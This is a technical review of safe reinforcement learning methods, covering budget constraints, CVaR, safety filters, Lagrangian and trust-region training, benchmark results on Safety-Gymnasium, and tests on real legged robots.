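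For a fixed number of steps, the best achievable value rises with the budget along a curve of straight segments, each less steep than the one before. A simple rule computes this curve by always giving the next unit of budget to the state where it adds the most value. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of steps, so long problems need approximations. The same curves can also be used to divide a total budget among many users. Carrara and colleagues later extended this kind of policy to continuous states.

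A strict budget can't grow after good news, because whatever the agent spends in an episode is gone for that episode. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, deal with budgets that must hold with probability one, and give landing an aircraft as an example where 99% may not be enough. The agent starts with a remaining budget of z = d, and after a step that costs c this becomes

z′ = (z − c) / γ

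Without discounting (γ = 1), the formula is plain subtraction. With γ = 0.9, using 0.4 of a budget of 1 leaves 0.6 / 0.9, or about 0.67, because a cost at the next step counts for only nine-tenths as much. The agent receives its normal reward while z is at least zero and an infinite penalty when z is below zero. Costs can't be negative here, so an agent that has exceeded its budget can never recover, and a limit on the total cost is equivalent to a limit at every step.

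The constraint is now part of an ordinary MDP, so Bellman's principle applies again, the best action depends only on the current state and the remaining budget, and any standard learning algorithm can be used. Sootla and colleagues make the change in a wrapper around the simulator and leave the algorithm unchanged. If training episodes start with different budgets, a single policy can learn to handle all of them. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead give the agent the multiplier as an extra input, which Sootla and colleagues consider a less intuitive sign of how close an episode is to its limit.

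Computers can't learn from infinite penalties, so in practice Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one and prove that the optimal value converges to that of the infinite-penalty problem as the penalty grows. With a finite penalty, the agent may still risk exceeding the budget. Suppose an action earns a reward of 1 and has a 1% chance of exceeding the budget. If the total penalty for doing so is 50, the expected loss is only 0.5 and the agent takes the action. The penalty has to be above 100 before the agent avoids it. The guarantee of probability one therefore applies to the idealised problem, and a trained agent only approaches it.

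### What remembering is worth

A two-step example shows how much an agent gains by tracking its costs. At each step it can play safe, which earns and costs nothing, or take a risk, which earns 1 and costs either 0 or 1 with equal chance. The total cost must never exceed 1. An agent that remembers its costs takes the first risk. If that costs nothing, which happens half the time, it takes the second risk too. Otherwise it plays safe. On average it earns 1 + 0.5 = 1.5.

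An agent without memory can't take both risks, because they would cost 2 in a quarter of episodes. Choosing at random doesn't help, since any chance of taking both leaves some chance of overspending. The agent has to give up one risk, so it earns at most 1. An agent with an average budget of 1 doesn't need memory here. It can take both risks every time and earn 2, although it overspends in a quarter of episodes.

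The form of the limit determines whether the agent has to keep track of its past. A policy based only on the current state can be as good as any other under an average budget, but a policy under a strict budget may also need the amount of budget used so far as an input.

An agent that doesn't remember its past costs can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan and Zhu, 2024) gives a two-step example with a strict budget of 1. The first step costs 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does, and the second offers a reward of x at a cost of 1. An agent that remembers the first cost can take the reward whenever that cost was 0, so it earns x/2 on average. An agent that doesn't remember can never take the reward, because the first step may have already used up the budget.

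### Limits that must hold at any time

McMahan and Zhu study what they call anytime constraints, under which the accumulated cost must stay within the budget B at every step of every possible episode:

P( c₁ + … + cₖ ≤ B for every step k ) = 1

If costs can't be negative, limiting the running total at every step is the same as a strict limit on the final total. The two limits differ when an agent can regain some of its budget. For a car, fuel burned is a cost and refuelling is a negative cost. A route can meet the limit on the final total and still be impossible to drive because the tank runs dry ten kilometres before a filling station.

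A policy that is optimal under an average budget can violate an anytime limit by any amount. For example, an action might earn 1 and cost 1,000 in one episode out of a thousand. Its average cost is 1, so an average budget of 1 allows it, although the rare episode costs a thousand times the budget. McMahan and Zhu prove the claim with a less telling example, in which the large cost occurs whatever the agent does, so no policy could have kept to the anytime limit.

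Lowering the average budget does not reliably fix this. In the example with the prize, an agent with an average budget of 1 can take the prize half the time, regardless of the first cost, and so incur a cost of 2 in a quarter of episodes. To rule that out, the operator would have to cut the average budget to 0.5, and then the agent could never take the prize.

Finding the best policy is much harder under anytime limits. McMahan and Zhu show that it is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because the knapsack problem is a special case. At each step, the agent can take or leave an item with a value and a weight, and the total weight must fit in the bag. Suppose the bag holds 10 and there are three items, one worth 10 that weighs 6 and two worth 7 that weigh 5 each. The best choice is to skip the first and take the other two, for a value of 14. If the weight only had to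 stay within 10 on average, the best policy would always take the first item and take one of the others 80% of the time. Its average value would be 15.6, but the bag would be overweight in 80% of episodes.

The difficulty comes from the strict limit, which rules out taking four-fifths of an item, and not from acting in sequence, since the knapsack problem is one-shot. A strict limit also makes the best value change abruptly. If the bag holds 9.9 instead of 10, the best strict value falls from 14 to 10, whereas the average-budget value falls only slightly, to about 15.5. With two or more anytime limits, even finding a policy that meets them all is NP-hard. However, some deterministic policy that tracks its costs is always optimal under an anytime limit, so a car, for example, would not need to choose its actions at random.

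In many practical cases the problem is still manageable. McMahan and Zhu add the accumulated cost to the state and keep only the totals the agent can reach without risking overspending. If costs are non-negative whole numbers and the budget is 100, there are at most 101 totals, and an ordinary algorithm can solve the problem. With finely graded costs, the number of totals can double at every step. An exact solution for 15 steps took them about a minute.

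They avoid this by rounding costs down to a coarser grid, which limits the number of totals but lets the agent overspend slightly. With a tolerance of 10%, problems of 100 steps took about two seconds to solve. The budget in that test was 100 and no step cost more than 1, so overspending was impossible and the test measured only speed. Another test, with 10 to 50 steps and smaller budgets, compared a policy that could overspend by up to 10% with one whose budget was cut beforehand to prevent overspending. The two earned almost the same, even in the trials where they differed most. All these problems were random knapsack problems, with no physics or other people involved.

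Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, show that a strict budget on non-negative costs is equivalent to limiting the cost of each step to whatever remains of the budget. The courier robot can always stay within that limit by taking no more shortcuts. An agent that doesn't always have a zero-cost action also needs recursive feasibility, or it may run out of permissible actions.

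### Chance constraints and the worst cases

An operator who finds an anytime limit too strict can instead use a chance constraint, which requires the probability of exceeding the budget to be at most δ. In the two-step example with δ = 10%, an agent that remembers its costs can take the second risk in 40% of the cases where the first one cost 1. It then exceeds the budget in 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10% of episodes and earns 1.7 on average, compared with 1.5 under the anytime limit.

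But the constraint counts only whether an episode goes over budget, not by how much. McMahan and Zhu point out that an agent that has already gone over therefore has no reason to stop. If a courier robot may exceed its budget in 5% of rounds, it will take every remaining shortcut once it is over. An average budget doesn't have this particular fault, because each further unit of harm still counts.

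Control engineers often use a joint chance constraint, which limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the episode. Wachi and colleagues describe it as hard to solve directly. A common substitute limits the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. For the courier's ten shortcuts, the expected number is 0.20 and the probability is about 18%, so the substitute is only slightly stricter. But if a robot tends to stay in an unsafe area for 50 steps once it gets there, one failure counts as 50, and the substitute makes the robot far more cautious than it needs to be.

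De Nijs and colleagues instead use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to be from its average. For 100 independent agents that each use between 0 and 1 unit of a resource, the chance of exceeding the average total by 15 units is at most exp(−2 × 15² / 100), about 1.1%. A planner with 65 units can therefore aim for an average total of 50 and run out at most 1.1% of the time, though the other 15 units usually go unused.

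Conditional value at risk (CVaR) takes account of the size of bad outcomes as well as their frequency. It is the average loss in the worst given share of cases. For the worst 5%, one first finds the loss that only 5% of cases exceed, called the value at risk, and then averages the losses beyond it. A standard formula for the cost X does both at once:

CVaR = min over ν of ( ν + E[ max(X − ν, 0) ] / 0.05 )

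The ν that gives the minimum is the value at risk, so a learning agent has only one extra number to tune. If the CVaR for the worst 5% is within the budget, at most 5% of episodes exceed the budget, so a CVaR limit implies the matching chance constraint. A CVaR limit also gives an agent that has already exceeded the budget a reason not to make things worse. Trading systems apply CVaR limits to losses, sometimes together with limits on drawdown, the fall in a portfolio's value from its highest point so far.

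CVaR limits can also be time inconsistent. Chow and Pavone give an example with only one possible policy, whose CVaR is over the limit when measured from the start but within it when measured from either of the states that can follow. This happens because the worst share of outcomes at the start is drawn from both branches together, and it can be worse than the worst share of either branch alone. A limit on variance, which is common in finance, can even force the agent to accept a higher cost than necessary. In another of their examples, the first step costs 0 or 10 with equal chance and the second would normally cost 10, so the total is 10 or 20 and its variance is 25. If the limit is below 25, the agent has to choose a second step that costs 20 whenever the first one cost nothing. This reduces the variance to zero, but the total is then always 20.

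A time-consistent alternative works backward from the end of the episode, applying the risk measure at each step to the risk already calculated for the next step. The final number no longer has a plain meaning such as "the average of the worst 5% of episodes", which makes it harder for an operator to choose the limit.

### Safety filters

All the limits so far are part of the problem the agent learns to solve. A safety filter is separate from the learned policy and replaces or blocks any action it classes as unsafe. One kind, the shield, typically enforces a rule written in formal logic, such as never entering a crossing while someone is on it. Another uses a control barrier function, whose value depends on the state and is positive as long as the system has some safety margin.

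For the car approaching a stationary lorry, the distance minus the stopping distance will do:

h = distance − v² / (2b)

At 38 metres and 15 metres per second, with the same brakes as before, h is about 23.9. A filter might let an action through only if h keeps at least half its value over the next second, so it must stay at about 12 or more. Accelerating at 4 metres per second squared would bring h down to −1.6, so the filter blocks it. Even holding the speed would bring h down to 8.9, so the car has to brake at about 1.3 metres per second squared. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so at least one action always passes. A filter that only required h to stay above zero would allow some acceleration now, with harder braking later.

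Like the earlier braking rules, this filter depends on a correct figure for braking performance. A filter can enforce an anytime budget if its state includes the remaining budget, but it can't enforce an average, because it checks one action in one episode and can't offset an episode with more harm against one with less.

| Form of limit | What it guarantees | What it must know | What it gives up |
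|---|---|---|---|
| Expected budget | Average cost over many episodes stays within the budget | Average costs, from a model or many trials | Control over single episodes and rare states |
| Chance constraint | At most a set share of episodes goes over budget | The odds of rare outcomes | Control over how bad those episodes get |
| CVaR limit | The worst share of episodes stays within the budget on average | The odds and the size of rare losses | Some reward, and often time consistency |
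| Anytime limit | No episode goes over budget at any step | The running cost and every cost that could occur | Fast exact solutions, and any action with even a tiny chance of overspending |
| Fixed limit per step | No single step costs more than the cap | The cost of each action before the agent takes it | Control over the total |
| Safety filter | The system stays in the safe set | A sound model of the system or a reliable estimate of danger | Some harmless actions, and any trade between episodes |

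These guarantees apply to a policy that already meets its limit, but an agent must first learn such a policy. Wachi and colleagues find that methods for budgets on total cost, average or strict, usually reach the required safety only once training has converged. Methods for limits on each step more often guarantee safety during training too. An agent that learns from a fixed set of old records can't break the limit during training because it takes no actions while it learns, but this approach depends on having enough data. McMahan and Zhu list as an open problem how to learn under an anytime limit without ever breaking it.

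## Simulated tasks: how agents learn to keep a budget, and how often they fail

Most experiments on learning under a budget take place in simulation, and the usual training method turns the Lagrangian into a loop.

### One round of training

Training starts with a policy, usually a neural network with random weights, and some initial value of λ. In each round, the program runs the policy for a batch of episodes and averages their total cost. It compares this average with the budget d and adjusts the multiplier:

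λ ← max(0, λ + η (measured cost − d))

Here η sets how fast λ changes. The max keeps λ from becoming negative, which would reward the agent for doing harm. The program then adjusts the policy's weights slightly to increase "reward − λ × cost", and the next round begins with the updated policy.

Suppose the budget is 25, η is 0.02 and λ is 0.5. If the average cost in a batch is 40, it is 15 over budget, so λ rises by 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 to 0.8. In the next policy update, one unit of cost counts as much as losing 0.8 units of reward. If the average cost in the next batch is 20, it is 5 under budget, so λ falls by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1 to 0.7.

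Most programs also train two networks, called critics. One predicts the future reward from a given state and action, and the other predicts the future cost. These predictions let the program evaluate an action before the episode ends.

### Why the cost swings

The multiplier λ adds up past excesses, so it keeps rising while harm is over budget, even if harm is already falling fast. It peaks just as harm reaches the budget. The agent then keeps reducing harm until λ has come down, and by then harm is far below the budget.

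A toy example shows the effect. Suppose an agent gains one unit of reward for each unit of cost, so it lowers its cost when λ is above 1 and raises it when λ is below 1. Its cost starts at 40, with λ at 0.8, and changes by 20 × (1 − λ) each round. With the same budget and η as before, its cost over the next rounds is 38, 31, 21, 13, 10, 13, 20, 30, 37 and 40, and then the cycle repeats. The average over a cycle is about 25, which meets the budget, but if training stops at an arbitrary round, the final policy may have a cost as low as 10 or as high as 40.

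Liu, Zhang and Cong (2026), in *SGPC*, attribute the swings in real training runs to the same mechanism. They suggest that the critics also contribute, because they learn mostly from behaviour that is over budget or close to it and can predict poorly once the policy is well within budget.

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel treated the swings as a control problem in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020). PID stands for proportional, integral and derivative, the three terms of a controller used in devices such as ovens and cruise control. The ordinary multiplier has only the integral term, which is the sum of past excesses. The proportional term depends on the present excess, so it shrinks as soon as the cost does. The derivative term depends on how fast the cost is rising, so it can raise λ before the agent exceeds the budget. Adding a proportional term of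 0.03 × (cost − 25) to the toy agent's λ changes its costs to 40, 29, 23, 21, 22, 24 and 25, after which they stay close to 25.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) had earlier introduced CPO, a method that does not use a slowly adjusted penalty on cost. At each update, CPO considers only policies that give each action a similar probability to the current policy. These policies form the trust region. Within it, CPO estimates how reward and cost would change, assuming that both change linearly, and takes the step with the highest predicted reward among those that keep predicted cost within budget. If no step in the region meets the budget, CPO reduces cost as fast as it can, regardless of reward.

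For instance, if the budget is 25 and the current cost is 23, CPO can take a step that adds 2 units of cost but not one that adds 3. If the current cost is 40 and the most that one step can cut is 4, CPO takes that step even if it sharply lowers the reward.

CPO's guarantee covers a single update. If the current policy is within budget, the next policy's expected cost can exceed the budget by at most an error term. This term grows with the size of the trust region and with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 when the discount factor γ is 0.99, so the bound can be far too loose to be useful. The guarantee applies to the average cost, not to single episodes. It also assumes exact values, while the program has only estimates from samples, and it does not limit the harm an agent does while its cost is still falling from 40.

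### The standard test tasks

In 2019 Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks, with the paper *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. A small robot on a flat floor has to reach a goal, press the right button or push a box while avoiding hazards. It senses its surroundings with a simulated lidar, which measures the distance to nearby objects. In the simplest tasks, each step in contact with a hazard uses 1 unit of the budget. The budget is usually 25 units for an episode of 1,000 steps, so the robot may be in contact with hazards for up to 2.5% of the episode.

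In the first comparisons, Lagrangian versions of two standard learning algorithms, TRPO and PPO, roughly kept to the budget but gave up a good deal of reward. CPO mostly stayed over budget because of its approximations. Ray and colleagues also recommended reporting the harm done over all of training, since an agent that ends up cautious may have crashed while learning.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues extended the tasks in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). It includes walking and swimming robots that must stay below a speed limit, and comes with a library of ready-made algorithms. Most current studies use it.

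Liu and colleagues ran eight of its tasks with a budget of 25, testing each method on 500 episodes after training. They paired the plain Lagrangian update with two learning algorithms, and the average cost was over budget in seven of the 16 results. PID control reduced that to five of 16. The plain update can also be erratic. On the Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot hops forward under a speed limit, one Lagrangian agent had average costs of 73, 7 and 390 at budgets of 25, 15 and 5.

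Their own method, SGPC, adds a second source of pressure on the policy. For each recorded state in a training batch, the program uses the cost critic to predict whether the policy's action would lead to a total cost over budget. If so, it tries a few dozen small random changes to the action, picks the one that best combines a low predicted excess with a small change, and pulls the policy towards it. A separate multiplier sets the strength of this pull. It can rise but never fall, so the pull doesn't weaken when the agent gets back within budget. SGPC's average cost was within budget on all eight tasks with both learning algorithms, and also on the four tasks that Liu and colleagues repeated at budgets of 15 and 5.

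SGPC often stayed far below the budget, and on several tasks it earned less reward than agents that used more of it. Individual episodes can also exceed the budget even when the average doesn't. On a task where a robot must reach a goal, one SGPC agent had an average cost of 12.6 with a standard deviation of 16.7. Costs can't be negative, so some episodes must have gone well over 25.

CPO did badly in this study too. Its average cost was over budget on six of the eight tasks. But the agents trained for only one to three million steps, and Liu and colleagues note that CPO was still improving on several tasks when training stopped.

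### A budget of zero

A budget of 25 would be unacceptable if each unit of cost were a collision with a person. In *SB-TRPO*, Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026) argue that a positive budget in such cases becomes just another setting to tune, and they set it to zero. With a budget of zero, an average limit and a strict one are the same, because costs that are never negative can average zero only if every episode has zero cost.

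The ordinary multiplier works badly when d is zero. Each update adds η × cost to λ, and cost is never negative, so λ can never fall. If λ starts too low, the agent is unsafe for a long time. If it gets too high, the agent stops doing the task and nothing brings λ back down. CPO has a different problem. It first cuts cost regardless of reward until it reaches a very cautious policy. Moving from there to a useful policy would usually raise the cost for a while, which CPO does not allow.

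SB-TRPO demands less of each update. It works out the step that would cut cost the most and the step that would raise reward the most, both within the trust region, and mixes them. The mixture must achieve at least a set fraction of the largest possible cut in cost, by default 75%. Say the cost step would lower the cost by 4 and the reward step would raise it by 2. The mixture then has to lower it by 3, so it consists of five-sixths cost step and one-sixth reward step:

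(5/6) × (−4) + (1/6) × 2 = −3

If the reward step alone lowers the cost by at least 3, the program takes the full step. Setting the fraction to 100% gives CPO.

Kanwar and colleagues compared SB-TRPO with 11 other methods on eight tasks, using the difficulty level with the most hazards for the navigation tasks. They reported the share of episodes without a single violation, which most studies leave out. For SB-TRPO, this share was 98% or more on three tasks, between 66% and 79% on four, and 47% on the task where a robot presses buttons. These are some of the results for that last task:

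| Method | Average reward | Average cost | Episodes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 1.9 | 15 | 47% |
| TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier | −0.72 | 15 | 62% |
| CPO | −3.2 | 5.8 | 76% |
| FOCOPS, a simplified relative of CPO | 9.9 | 88 | 15% |

SB-TRPO and the Lagrangian agent have the same average cost, and both would pass the usual test with a budget of 25. But SB-TRPO breaks the rule in 53% of episodes, compared with 38% for the Lagrangian agent. The Lagrangian agent's bad episodes must be worse, averaging about 39 units of cost compared with about 28 for SB-TRPO. An operator who has to stop work after any contact would strongly prefer the Lagrangian agent, while one who pays for repairs by the hour might not care which agent runs the robot.

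Kanwar and colleagues conclude that SB-TRPO best balances safety and task performance, but that conclusion depends partly on their scoring. Their "safe reward" counts the reward from clean episodes and gives zero for the rest, so an agent that breaks the rule in every episode scores zero, which is higher than the score of an agent that never breaks it but earns a slightly negative reward. The negative rewards in the table do mean that the cautious agents hardly perform the task. But even the most cautious of the 12 methods broke the rule in about a quarter of episodes on the button task, and they acknowledge that SB-TRPO does not come close to guaranteeing safety on the hardest tasks.

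P3O, another of the methods, bears on the dispute over penalties because its penalty is close to fixed. The penalty weight rises steadily to a preset ceiling and stays there. When the robot had to push a box, P3O had about as many clean episodes as SB-TRPO and earned somewhat less reward. With the swimming robot, it earned more than twice the reward, but 88% of its episodes were clean, compared with 98% for SB-TRPO. It did worse on Hopper, where its average cost was 8.9 and SB-TRPO's was practically zero. So an almost fixed penalty can do reasonably well when the budget is zero, although someone still has to choose the ceiling.

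### Harm during training

All these figures describe agents near or after the end of training. Kanwar and colleagues trained each agent for 20 million steps, or 20,000 episodes of 1,000 steps. On a task where the robot has to reach a goal, SB-TRPO ended with an average cost of 18 per episode. Even at that rate from the first episode, its total cost during training would have been 360,000, and a real robot would have been wrecked long before the end.

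*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) requires the expected cost to stay within budget in every training episode. The agent doesn't know how the world responds to its actions, so it randomly draws many models of the world that fit what it has seen so far. It then looks for the policy with the highest expected reward whose expected cost is within a slightly reduced budget in every model. If one model is close enough to the truth, the policy is also safe in reality. As data come in, the models grow more alike and the agent can be less cautious.

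An agent that only repeats what it knows to be safe may never find anything better. Many methods add a reward bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, but engineers have to tune its size. Vignola and colleagues replace the bonus with another constraint: in each episode, the agent must visit enough states where it is unsure what will happen. The constraint has no effect if the most rewarding safe policy already meets it. Once no safe policy can meet it, little is left to learn and training stops.

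They prove that, with high probability, every policy the agent uses during training keeps its expected cost within budget, though single episodes may still exceed it. The proof assumes a known limit on how wrong the agent's initial model can be, and at least one policy that is safe under every model within that limit. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because an agent that knows nothing cannot tell which first action is safe.

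The number of models needed is a practical obstacle. Suppose a random model has a 13.5% chance of being close enough to the truth in any one of the quantities that describe the state. With three quantities, the chance that it is close in all of them is about 0.25%, so the agent needs roughly 1,200 models to be 95% sure of having a good one. With ten, it needs about 1.5 billion. Vignola and colleagues say that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof of the guarantee doesn't cover that smaller number.

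The method was tested on two classic small problems, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a moving cart. Over five training runs on each, the agent stayed within its limit in every episode and ended with nearly the best possible reward. A version that ignored uncertainty by checking only the average model broke the limit on both problems.

### Learning from records

Learning only from old records, known as offline learning, avoids harm during training, but the result depends on what the records happen to contain.

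*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies a popular method that treats the problem as prediction. A network learns from records to predict which action a person or program took, given the state and the reward and cost that followed. An operator then enters a high reward and a low cost, and the network predicts the action that would have preceded them. The paper gives an upper bound on how far the result can miss these targets. The bound is proportional to 1/α + 2, where α is the smallest share, across starting states, of recorded episodes that achieved the requested combination. If that share falls from 10% to 1%, the bound becomes 8.5 times as large. The method therefore isn't reliable when few recorded episodes combine high reward with low cost. The network also tries to match the requested cost, although a budget only requires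 staying at or below it.

In *Beyond Hard Constraints*, Brahmanage and Kumar (2026) separate limiting cost from earning reward. Their program first ignores the reward and learns from the records the least further cost that any policy could achieve after each action. It then trains an agent that knows its remaining budget and takes only actions whose least further cost fits within it. Since the program learns these costs without reference to the reward, it needs no λ and avoids the swings that adjusting λ can cause.

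When outcomes are random, subtracting each cost from the budget can leave the agent with too little to continue. Suppose it has a budget of 10 and takes an action that costs 1. It then reaches, with equal chance, a state where the least further cost is 2 or one where it is 12. The least expected total is 1 + 7 = 8, so the action fits the budget with 2 units to spare. But subtraction leaves 9 in both states, which is too little in the second. Brahmanage and Kumar instead set the new budget to the least further cost from the state reached plus the 2 spare units. This gives 4 or 14, which average to the same 9 that subtraction leaves. They prove that the expected cost then stays within the original budget, though an unlucky episode can exceed it.

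In a small grid world with known odds, a linear programme gives the best possible policy. The new method matched it when there was no randomness, but with more randomness it was a little too cautious and earned slightly less.

They also tested the offline version on 38 standard tasks, each with three budgets. Its average cost was within budget on all 38, and on 16 it earned the highest reward of the methods that met the budget on average. Individual results again varied widely, though. On one button task, the average cost was 79% of the budget with a standard deviation of 210%, so some results were several times over budget.

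The same study used about two years of ship movements from the Singapore Strait, where nobody could let an agent learn by trial and error. In a simulator, the agent steered one ship through the most congested fifth of the situations while the other ships repeated their recorded routes. It received a cost for coming within 555 metres of another vessel. The agent came that close 26% of the time, compared with 30% for the captains in the records.

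However, the captains always reached their destination, while the agent did so only 88% of the time and at a lower average speed. One competing method cut close encounters to 11% but never reached the destination. The other ships also couldn't react to the agent, whereas a real captain will turn or call on the radio when a nearby ship does something odd. Brahmanage and Kumar call the drop from 30% to 26% meaningful, but with a standard deviation of 3 points over three training runs, it is weak evidence that the agent navigates more safely than people do.

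### When nobody has put a number on the harm

Every method described so far needs a cost for each step. A person watching a robot can often say whether the whole run was acceptable, but not how bad each step was. In *TRACES*, Low and Kumar (2025) infer the cost of each step from such verdicts. Their method, TraCeS, isn't given the budget either.

TraCeS trains a network to give each step a factor between 0 and 1 as it processes a run. The product of the factors so far is the network's estimate of the probability that the run is acceptable, and training fits these estimates to the verdicts. If the estimate falls from 0.9 to 0.45 at the fortieth step, that step has a factor of 0.5. The cost of a step is the negative logarithm of its factor, which is 0.69 for this step and 0 for a step that leaves the estimate unchanged. TraCeS sets the budget at 0.105, the negative logarithm of 0.9, so that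 at least 90% of runs should be acceptable. It then enforces this budget with the usual multiplier. Its policy also receives a summary of the run so far, which serves much the same purpose as a remaining budget.

Low and Kumar tested this on 12 simulated tasks with a hidden budget of 25, and TraCeS kept its average cost below 25 on all of them. A Lagrangian agent that knew the true costs and the budget exceeded the budget on three of the eight tasks in the main comparison, but by only 3 to 4 units. It also earned more reward than TraCeS on most of the eight tasks, for example about 3,000 compared with 2,400 on a task with a running robot, so the results don't show that guessed costs are better than true ones. The averages also don't show whether TraCeS reached its own target of 90% acceptable runs.

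The inferred costs were highest around the step where the true cost passed 25. The network had learned when a run becomes unacceptable, but not how harmful each step was, which the verdicts could not teach it. The verdicts came from a script that had access to the true costs and made no mistakes. TraCeS used between about 2,700 and 5,800 verdicts per task. At a minute each, a person would need 46 to 97 hours to provide them, and two people might judge the same run differently.

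### What simulation leaves out

In all these tasks except TraCeS, the agent immediately receives the exact cost of each step from the simulator. A warehouse robot has to detect with its own sensors that it has brushed against someone, and if they miss the contact, the multiplier falls as though nothing had happened. Mistakes in simulation also cause no delay, because the program starts a new episode after a crash. Simulations routinely run for 20 million steps, which would take a physical robot acting 20 times a second more than 11 days of uninterrupted work.

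The tasks are also few. Kanwar, Liu, Low, Brahmanage and their co-authors all test on Hopper, and most of their other tasks come from the same small family. Methods whose settings were chosen on these tasks will tend to score better on them than on a new one. Another problem is that each team runs its rivals' methods itself. In the study by Liu and colleagues, CPO had an average cost of 61 on Hopper, with a budget of 25 and a million steps of training. In the study by Kanwar and colleagues, it had a cost of zero, with a budget of zero and 20 million steps.

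The bigger gap is that nearly all the methods compared are sequential learners. The comparisons therefore show which learner keeps a budget best, but they give little evidence on whether agents that act in sequence need their own kind of constraint handling. Outside the grid world, no comparison includes a planner that knows the simulator's physics and solves the whole problem in advance, or again at every step, although such a planner could have a perfect model only in a simulator.

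## Experiments on physical robots

Trial and error would soon wreck a real robot, so engineers usually train in simulation and test only the finished policy on the machine. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *ECO* with BRUCE, a humanoid robot 70 cm tall and weighing 4.8 kg. They ran 8,192 simulated copies in parallel, in 24-second episodes. No simulator matches a robot exactly, so they varied the floor friction, payload, motor strength and delay before each action, and pushed the simulated robots every few seconds. After about ten hours of training, they copied the policy onto the robot.

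The energy budget applied only during training. The multiplier λ and the energy measurements that adjust it are part of the training program, and only the policy network is copied to the robot. The network reads the joint angles, speeds and tilt, and 100 times a second it outputs a target position for each leg joint. A simple controller turns these targets into motor torques. If walking takes more energy on the real floor than it did on the simulated one, nothing raises λ. The policy also doesn't receive the total energy used so far as an input, so it can't use less late in a walk to make up for using too much at the start. The same is true of the other walking robots described below.

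### Limits in physical units

Engineers who train walking robots often combine ten or more reward terms, and finding the right weights can take months. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) kept only three terms, which reward following speed commands, using little torque and moving smoothly. They turned the rest into 11 constraints of two types. A probabilistic constraint limits how often something undesirable happens, such as a joint leaving its permitted range. An average constraint limits the mean of a physical quantity, such as the speed at which a foot slides over the ground. An engineer who wants the feet to rise at least 10 cm can enter 0.1 metres as the limit. Both types set budgets that apply in expectation, so neither rules out individual violations.

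They trained six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas in simulation, with masses from 11 to 135 kg. They had to change only one of the three reward weights, the one for torque. They also adjusted several constraints to each robot's size, and chose Atlas's permitted hip angles after watching videos of it walking. A new robot still took some engineering, but this mostly meant setting limits in metres and degrees, which are easier to judge than reward weights.

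Two of the four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked on real stairs, steep and slippery slopes, loose planks, a moving cart and piles of leaves with hidden obstacles. Raibo climbed a slope of about 32° at 1 metre per second. By changing only the constraints, Kim and colleagues also got a real robot to bound instead of trot, and to crawl under an obstacle.

They checked only three of the 11 constraints outdoors, because Raibo's sensors measure only those directly. Over about 25 minutes, the costs for joint angle, joint speed and torque were 0.007, 0.001 and 0.002, all well below the limit of 0.025. In simulation, the first two costs were higher, at 0.015 and 0.004, and the torque cost was lower, at 0.001, but the ground was also different.

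Each of the 12 joints counts for a twelfth of the torque cost, so a cost of 0.002 over 25 minutes adds up to 36 seconds if the joints exceeded their torque limits one at a time, or 3 seconds if they all did so together. The limit on the cost would have allowed up to seven and a half minutes, which is far too long for a motor that a single overload can damage.

### Cutting off future reward

Engineers have long ended simulated episodes when a robot falls, so the agent loses all the reward it could still have earned. *CaT* ("constraints as terminations"; Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) extends this to smaller violations, for which the agent loses only part of its future reward. At every step, the program divides each violation by the largest recent violation of the same constraint and multiplies the result by a maximum probability. The highest of these numbers is δ, the probability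 that future reward ends there. The program multiplies all reward from that step on by 1 − δ instead of ending it at random, and the simulated robot keeps moving.

Their robot, the four-legged Solo-12, should not apply more than 3 newton metres of torque at any joint. Suppose a joint applies 3.5, the largest recent excess is 2 and the ceiling is 25%. Then

δ = 0.25 × (0.5 / 2) = 0.0625

and all later reward counts for about 94% of its normal value. A second violation of the same size lowers that to 88%. The ceiling is 100% for knocks to the body or knees and for feet that hit the ground too hard. For everything else it rises from 5% to 25% during training, so early mistakes cost little.

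Ending all future reward at any violation did not work. There were more than 60 constraints, and an untrained robot is nearly always breaking at least one, so it never receives any reward and cannot learn which movements are better. In simulation, two versions of this rule both ended with a reward of zero.

Chane-Sane and colleagues then tested the real robot on an indoor course, where motion-capture cameras tracked its position so that a computer could supply the shape of the ground around it. They compared three versions of their method. One rewards the robot for following speed commands, and another makes following them a further constraint. Both apply style rules, such as keeping the body level, only on flat ground, whereas the third applies them everywhere. The team trained each version four times and gave every trained policy ten attempts at each obstacle, for a total of 480 attempts.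 The table gives the success rate, followed by the share of time that at least one joint exceeded the torque limit.

| Obstacle | Commands as a reward | Commands as a constraint | Style rules everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100%; 0.08% | 97.5%; 0.5% | 50%; 2.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5%; 0.3% | 85%; 1.8% | 40%; 4.8% |
| Slope | 97.5%; 0.3% | 95%; 1.2% | 30%; 2.0% |
| Platform as high as the robot's body | 77.5%; 1.1% | 85%; 3.4% | 17.5%; 5.4% |
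| Average | 79.4%; 0.5% | 90.6%; 1.7% | 34.4%; 3.7% |

The first version often didn't attempt to climb the stairs sideways, which protected its motors but left the task undone. Turning the task into a constraint made the robot attempt it more often, but more than tripled the time over the torque limit. The third version did worse on both counts. A robot can't keep its body level while climbing a platform, and trying to do so seems to have strained the joints, so a badly chosen limit can make another limit harder to keep.

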